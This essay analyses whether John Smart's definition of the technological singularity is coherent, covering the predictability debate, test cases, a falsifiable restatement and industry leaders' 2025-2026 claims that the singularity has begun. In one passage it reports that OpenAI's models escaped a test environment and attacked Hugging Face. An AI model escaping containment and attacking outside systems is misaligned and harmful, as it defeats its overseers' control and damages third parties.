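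Being able to follow a change as it happens is different from being able to predict its outcome. An explosion is over too quickly for anyone to follow, but an engineer who knows the charge can estimate the size of the crater. Anyone can watch a tossed coin land, but hardly anyone can predict the result. A chess player who faces a program rated 1,600 points higher can't predict its moves, but the odds are about 10,000 to one that the program will win.

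Speed alone mainly makes detailed prediction impractical. If the insiders were fast but no cleverer than people, outsiders could in principle work out what they would do next, but 19,000 years would pass for the insiders during an analysis that took outsiders a week. Vinge, however, expects a wall because he thinks less intelligent minds can't understand more intelligent ones. That reason doesn't apply to Smart's 2001 sentence, which doesn't require greater intelligence.

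Bostrom argued in 1998 that Vinge had combined three separate claims: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that the result is unpredictable. The first two could be true and the third false, and whether a singularity had happened would then be only a question of wording. He also pointed out that the third claim is strong, because if people can't know what will follow, they have no reason to try to steer toward a good outcome.

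Bostrom thought some things were predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. If its makers gave it their own values, the future would follow one of a fairly small number of paths, each leading toward whatever those values favoured most. Even then, people might not be able to calculate what such a world would look like, or imagine living in it. This argument assumes the makers get the values right, which Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* treats as a very hard problem.

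Hanson, also in 1998, criticized Vinge's comparison of humans among posthumans to goldfish among humans. He argued that goldfish don't understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can, and so could understand a good deal about more capable minds, especially if someone explained it to them. Groups also manage systems that are too complex for any one member. Hanson expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, rather than impossible to foresee beyond a particular point. His reply is convincing about general principles, but less so about details, because an explanation that takes a person years to absorb may be out of date before it is finished.

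The physicist Michael Nielsen added that a prediction need not be certain, but only has to distinguish more likely futures from less likely ones. Physics can rule some futures out entirely. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. If quantum mechanics is correct, this limit applies to a superintelligence too.

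Hutter combines the two positions. He thinks outsiders will soon be unable to follow what insiders do, but he still makes general predictions about the insiders. If they compete, those that seek more computing power will get it and multiply, so computing power will stay scarce however much there is. He also expects their society to become more and more like a group of AIXIs. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that would make the best possible decisions if it had unlimited computing power. No real computer can run it, but people can already prove things about it.

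Kurzweil argues for predictability by analogy with gases. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics reliably predict the behaviour of the whole gas. He thinks one can likewise forecast the overall power of information technology without knowing which company or project will succeed.

The analogy works only if there are many independent parts whose variations cancel out. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of parts. With a trillion molecules it is about a millionth as large as with one, but with a hundred companies it is still a tenth as large. If a single AI system came to direct most research, its choices would decide the outcome, because nothing would cancel them out.

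Smart's own prediction doesn't depend on such averages. According to The Kurzweil Library, he saw the singularity as the inevitable result of "MEST" compression, the tendency for each computation to need less matter, energy, space and time. If that tendency continued through the singularity, people could predict the direction of change even when they could no longer follow it. This may explain how Smart could reject Vinge's wall and still expect that biological humans wouldn't understand the world after the singularity.

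## Whether the definition is coherent or only rhetorical

Smart's definition would be incoherent if its conditions contradicted one another, and needlessly complicated if meeting one always meant meeting the rest. We can test for both faults using familiar processes, because several meet some of the conditions but not others.

### Five test cases

Biological evolution is self-catalysing and independent of humans, but slow. Living things make more living things, and some products of evolution, such as sexual reproduction, probably speed up later evolution. This went on for more than three billion years without human involvement. But the brains of human ancestors took nearly two million years to double in size.

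High-frequency trading is far too fast for people to follow, but it is not self-catalysing. Computers buy and sell shares within microseconds, but one trade doesn't make the next any faster. Trading firms do spend their profits on faster equipment, but this takes months and depends on human engineers. Feedback can also occur within a single day, as on 6 May 2010, when falling prices triggered automatic selling that pushed prices down further but didn't change the trading programs. The Dow Jones index fell about 9% before regaining most of the loss within half an hour.

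The industrial economy is self-catalysing. Early steam engines, for example, pumped water out of coal mines, which supplied the coal for more steam engines. But the economy depends on human work, and it is slow, since world output takes about 23 years to double. Because it fails the conditions of both speed and independence from humans, it can't be used to show that the two are separate.

A change can be effectively instantaneous to a government without being independent of humans, because individuals can act much faster than institutions. In a bank run, for example, customers withdraw their money because other customers are doing so, which makes the run self-catalysing. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw 42 billion dollars, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Every withdrawal followed from human decisions, yet no parliament could have passed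 a law in time.

A nuclear chain reaction meets all three conditions. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. If each split causes two more and a generation takes ten nanoseconds, nearly a kilogram of uranium splits in 80 doublings, which take less than a microsecond. Once the reaction starts in a bomb, nobody can direct or stop it.

| Process | Self-catalysing | Independent of humans | Effectively instantaneous to a parliament | Technological change |
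|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological evolution | yes | yes | no | no |
| High-frequency trading | no | in labour only | yes | no |
| Industrial economy | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bank run | yes | no | yes | no |
| Chain reaction in a bomb | yes | yes, once it starts | yes | no |

The three conditions are consistent, because one process meets all of them. They are also distinct, because evolution fails only the speed condition, trading only the feedback condition, and the bank run only the independence condition.

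The chain reaction also shows that the definition needs the words "technological change", because a bomb releases energy but produces nothing better than itself. The Foresight Institute quotes John von Neumann describing a comparable explosion in technology. He thought machines that build machines have a critical size. Below it, each generation is simpler than the last, but above it, each machine can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities" than itself. A technological singularity would need this kind of growth, in which the products improve as well as multiply.

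### "Soon after all of the above"

The Acceleration Watch version of the definition, which Danaylov quotes, requires autonomy, superhuman complexity or effectively instantaneous self-improvement, "or if only one of these at first, soon after all of the above". The quoted clause adds a prediction to the definition, that if one of these appears first, the others will soon follow.

Suppose AI surpasses humans in mental complexity in 2035, but in 2065 people still do part of the research and technology still improves slowly enough for parliaments to keep up. On one reading, the singularity happened in 2035 and Smart was wrong to predict that the other two conditions would soon follow. On another, it had not happened, because those conditions weren't met. A defender could also say that 30 years is still "soon" for an event Smart placed within a 120-year range. The definition's wording doesn't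 rule out any of these readings.

The choice between "or" and "and" can matter a lot. If each of the three conditions independently has a 50% chance of being true by some date, the chance that at least one is true is 87.5%, but the chance that all three are true is only 12.5%. If the conditions always arrive together, both chances are 50%. Smart can treat "or" and "and" as nearly the same because he predicts that once one condition is met, the others will soon follow.

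There is better reason to expect some of the conditions to arrive together than others. By Amdahl's law, the time people take in each improvement cycle limits its overall speed, so effectively instantaneous self-improvement would have to involve almost no human labour. But a system could become independent of people without becoming fast, as Roden's gradual disconnection illustrates.

Greater intelligence may not bring speed either. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that look for improvements by testing hypotheses. At each step, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction p of the hypotheses is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

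β + (1 − β)p.

If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks useful ones 4.8 times as often as an agent with a β of 0.1. This advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it never exceeds ninefold, the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed about 902 units of time to find every improvement when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one.

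In this model, a superintelligent agent may improve technology only slowly because it has to wait for experiments. Luuk assumes that intelligence helps an agent choose tests but can't make a test quicker or replace it with a calculation. The simulation therefore can't show that experiments will always be this slow. It does show how AI could surpass humans for decades without meeting Smart's condition on speed, so "soon" is a forecast that needs its own evidence.

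The same version describes the change as "permanent and irreversible". This adds another difficulty, because nobody can confirm during a change that it will never reverse.

### A version that could be false

These problems disappear if the definition requires all its conditions at once and states its thresholds. Transpolitica also insists that every part of its definition matters, but two of its four parts are comprehensively superhuman AI and an unforeseeable outcome, neither of which was in Smart's 2001 sentence. A restatement closer to Smart is that a technological singularity is under way if, throughout a period of D years,

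1. a named measure of technology, A, keeps growing by a factor F within a fraction ε of the time τ that unenhanced humans need for a named response;
2. the feedback exponent in A's growth equation is at least r while human work and other outside inputs stay constant; and
3. the human share of each improvement cycle is at most h.

This leaves seven free parameters. The sample values below are only one possible choice.

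| Parameter | What it determines | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| A | what has to change | world economic output, corrected for inflation |
| F | how large a change counts | 1.06, about two years of growth at 3% |
| τ | how long people need to respond | two years, to pass a law |
| ε | the largest timescale ratio that counts as instantaneous | 10% |
| r | how strong the feedback must be | 1, enough to maintain exponential growth |
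| h | how much human work is allowed | 1% of the cycle |
| D | how long all this must last | one year |

With these values, world output would have to grow by 6% every 73 days, or about 34% a year, which is close to Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. A cut-off of 1% instead of 10% would require output to grow about 18-fold in a year.

Other parameter choices make the condition on speed too easy to meet. If the response time is a human generation of 27 years, growth of 2.2% a year is enough, and the world economy already grows faster than that. If A is METR's time horizon for AI systems and F is 2, A doubles in 12% to 17% of the two years allowed for a law, which fails at a cut-off of 10% but passes at 20%. People who agree on all the data can therefore still disagree about whether change is effectively instantaneous, unless they first agree on the parameters.

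People can refute claims that use the definition, though not the definition itself. With the sample values, a claim that the singularity is under way is false if world output grows by less than 34% over the year, or if people still take up 5% of each improvement cycle. Smart's forecast, made in 2001, allowed up to 140 years, so it would fail if 2141 passed without a year that met the definition.

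His prediction that the conditions arrive together could fail much sooner. Suppose "soon" means ten years, and AI systems take over all AI research in 2030. If the world economy is still growing by 3% a year in 2040, the prediction is wrong.

### A borrowed word

Critics also object to the word "singularity". Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* compares a singularity in physics to dividing by zero, but nothing in Smart's definition becomes infinite or undefined. The word still sounds mathematical, so readers may assume that someone has calculated a date from an equation. Smart has no such equation, so people can keep calling the event near, as Kelly objected.

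The word "singularity" also has very different meanings. According to Transpolitica, Singularity University uses it for the disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, finds that it can mean either artificial superintelligence, which many writers consider one of the greatest threats to humanity, or humans who use technology to overcome disease and ageing. Readers can easily take an argument for one as an argument for the other.

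Eden defends the metaphor by arguing that quantities such as density become infinite, "or rather meaningless", at the centre of a black hole, and that an IQ score would likewise become meaningless for a mind far beyond the human range. This reasonably defends a definition based on superintelligence, but not Smart's 2001 sentence, which is about speed, because a doubling time of one second would still be meaningful.

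An older use of the word doesn't involve infinity. Transpolitica cites an 1873 essay in which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", where an influence too small to notice has enormous results. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest on fire. Prediction becomes impossible at such points, so this sense of the word suits Vinge's definition better than Smart's.

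The word "singularity" therefore fits Smart's definition poorly, but that doesn't make the concept incoherent. Physicists still use the word "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", even though they can split atoms. The name is a problem only when people infer things from it that the definition doesn't support, such as that the singularity must have an exact date.

### The charge of faith

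A more serious objection is that people believe in the singularity as they would in a religion. Eden cites two essays that make this charge, both from *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 collection he edited with three colleagues.

In "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello compare the singularity to the miracles of Christianity, since both are important events that nobody living has seen and that lie far from the present in time. Belief in such an event can still be rational if a sound argument or good evidence supports it. They find neither for the singularity and conclude that its believers are fideists, people who hold that faith doesn't need the support of reason or evidence. They do not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

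The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asks whether the hope that people could live forever as software is science or faith. In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he finds people who feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and hope to enter that world in new and better bodies.

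Smart's definition matches only part of this pattern. It includes no promise of immortality or new bodies, and no claim that the world afterwards will be perfect. But his wider theory treats the singularity as the inevitable next step in history, and his forecast is hard to disprove because its dates moved later with each reprinting. The charge made by Bringsjord and his colleagues is therefore the most serious for Smart, because it concerns his reasons for believing in the event rather than his hopes for it.

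Eden defends the debate against its critics. He complains that they often attack the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, and he cites an American think tank that called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He agrees that some accounts of the singularity are implausible or incoherent. In 2009 he and his colleagues could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking, because the accounts disagreed about whether the singularity was an event or a period and whether there had been others before it. They organised conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, then invited people on both sides to write for the book and printed a critic's short reply after each essay.

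This is good evidence that people can discuss the singularity in an ordinary academic way. For example, Eden reports that one contributor, Eric Chaisson, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to consider the next step more important than earlier ones. Someone who treated the singularity as a single article of faith could not separate these claims. But a legitimate debate can be about a false or poorly defined claim. Eden is also mainly concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI, which could be real even if technology never changed fast enough to meet Smart's definition.

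Another reply is that the religious use of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his theory because it resembled the biblical creation. Most physicists accepted a hot, dense beginning after radio astronomers reported its leftover radiation in 1965, a measurement that didn't depend on Lemaître's religion or his critics' suspicion of it.

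This reply works when someone uses Geraci's comparison to argue that the singularity won't happen. It doesn't answer Bringsjord and his colleagues, who object that the arguments for the singularity are missing. Answering them requires arguments and evidence, and there are more of both than there were in 2013. Researchers have since estimated the returns to AI research, measured how quickly AI systems improve and worked out under what conditions feedback would sustain itself. Those estimates leave the outcome uncertain, but someone who bases a forecast on them, and would revise it if they changed, is not a fideist. Most of the evidence concerns AI research, so it gives much less support to the claim that technology as a whole will change faster than parliaments can respond.

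### Claims that the singularity has begun

Since 2025, some of the most powerful people in the AI industry have said that the singularity is no longer in the future. Their wording shows which of Smart's conditions, if any, they have in mind.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most detailed claim in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* (10 June 2025), which begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He gave three examples of feedback: AI helps researchers build better AI, its earnings pay for more computers, and robots may soon build other robots.

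Altman called AI-assisted research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he said is not the same as a system "completely autonomously updating its own code". He also expected the change to be slow enough for people to follow. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve", and that living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He therefore claimed only the first of Smart's three conditions and more or less denied the other two.

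It does contain one passage about speed, where Altman writes that progress would be very different if people could do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. These would be tenfold and 120-fold speed-ups. Measured against a two-year law, the first just reaches a 10% cut-off, and the second passes even the stricter 1% cut-off. But Altman presents both only as possibilities.

The blog post *Thanks For the Memos* criticises the essay for trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when its author thinks the opposite is the default. The word "gentle" is reassuring, but "event horizon" and "takeoff" suggest something nobody can stop, so readers can come away with either impression.

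A year after describing a larval stage, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). These remarks don't address any of Smart's conditions.

The interview came out shortly after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the AI did not set its own goals or become able to sustain itself. The models were still working on a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Jackson's reply addresses the AI's independence from people and their power to stop it, but not how fast the change happened or whether it led to further change.

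Elon Musk has announced the singularity several times. LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he had told the *Moonshots* podcast "we have entered the technological singularity", which he compared to an event horizon, a point of no return. He added that AI was growing exponentially because of better algorithms, chips and data. Exponential growth need not be fast, and Musk did not say that this growth no longer depended on people. Electrek (2026) quotes him saying "2026 is the year of the Singularity" and notes that he had earlier predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

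On 31 January he was more restrained. Commenting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, he wrote "Just the very early stages of the singularity", according to Fortune (2026). He added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. This is true, since humanity's 19 terawatts is about a twenty-thousandth of a billionth, but the comparison measures the room for growth rather than the speed of technological change.

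In the summer, Musk based his claim that the singularity had arrived on AI's greater-than-human ability. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as saying "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." He made a similar claim on 22 November, two days after Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity," Musk wrote, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

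The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both men were arguing about intelligence, not the speed of change. Even if the proof is correct, a person worked on it, and one proof can't show how fast technology as a whole is changing.

| Claim | Change feeds itself | Independent of humans | Effectively instantaneous | Other grounds |
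|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | yes, in a "larval" form | not completely | no, "bit by bit" | past the "event horizon" |
| Musk, 7 January 2026 | not mentioned | not mentioned | only "exponentially" | a point of no return |
| Musk, 31 January 2026 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | AI agents' social network; energy use |
| Altman, July 2026 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | none given |
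| Musk, summer 2026 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | "superhuman at many things" |
| Musk, November 2026 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned | superintelligence |

Under the restated definition with its sample values, all these claims are false. World output is growing by about 3% a year, not the 34% the definition requires. Axios notes that people still choose the goals of AI research, check its results and oversee the computers, so the process still depends on them. The feedback condition is the closest to being met, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the AI research loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself.

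Altman and Musk did not say they were using Smart's definition, and Altman's essay makes more sense in Kurzweil's terms, as the start of a period that will transform human life. But this reading makes the claim hard to test because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, if the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new ability of AI as another sign that it has arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was vaguer still. Axios quotes him as saying that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which does not specify how many months of progress remain before we reach it.

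### How far researchers share a meaning

Inconsistent use of the term "singularity" makes such claims harder to judge. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, people have used it variously to stress acceleration, feedback or the unknowability of what follows, and researchers who work on AI alignment no longer use it much. They prefer narrower terms such as "intelligence explosion" for the feedback and "hard takeoff" for a sudden transition to superintelligence. These terms make it easier to state views that "singularity" tends to obscure. The researcher Paul Christiano, for example, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but expects a slow takeoff.

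Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found more agreement. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations for 40 to 60 minutes each. They report that participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in "relatively similar" ways. Only two disliked the term "intelligence explosion".

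Participants used the four terms alike, but this is weak evidence that experts share a meaning of "singularity". The interviewers gave participants a definition of "intelligence explosion" when the term first came up, which may account for some of the agreement, but they had no definition of "singularity". Participants may also not have distinguished between the terms, although feedback, speed and superintelligence can occur separately.

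The definition they heard covers part of Smart's. It describes AI that develops better AI, faster each time, until the process is "self-sustaining and no longer requires human intervention". It includes feedback, independence and acceleration, but it doesn't compare the speed with how quickly people can respond.

One researcher at a leading company said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good". The researcher saw the singularity as an event horizon because they could not picture what it would be like to have built something that improves itself so quickly. This is Vinge's sense of the term, though the researcher's reason is speed.

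The participants agreed more about how the process would begin than about where it would lead. Seventeen described AI systems that first help with programming, then work more independently and eventually do research. But while most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research, more of the academics expected major obstacles. One company researcher objected to the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start working one day, because it seemed "much more gradual". Smart's definition concerns the later part of the process, about which the participants agreed least.

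The sample also limits the result. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (about 14%) took part. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through referrals and personal contacts, which means many participants already knew the subject well. A better test would give researchers no definitions and ask them which of several described cases are singularities. One case could be AI that does all AI research while the economy grows at 3%.

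In the interviews, Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One participant, a forecasting researcher, answered that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the abstract risk behind it. Vague limits, however, may cover too much. A ban on self-improvement might cover even a compiler, a program that automatically makes other programs run faster. The restated definition involves the same trade-off. Growth of 34% in world output is easy to check, but AI systems could have taken over all AI research years before the economy grew that fast.
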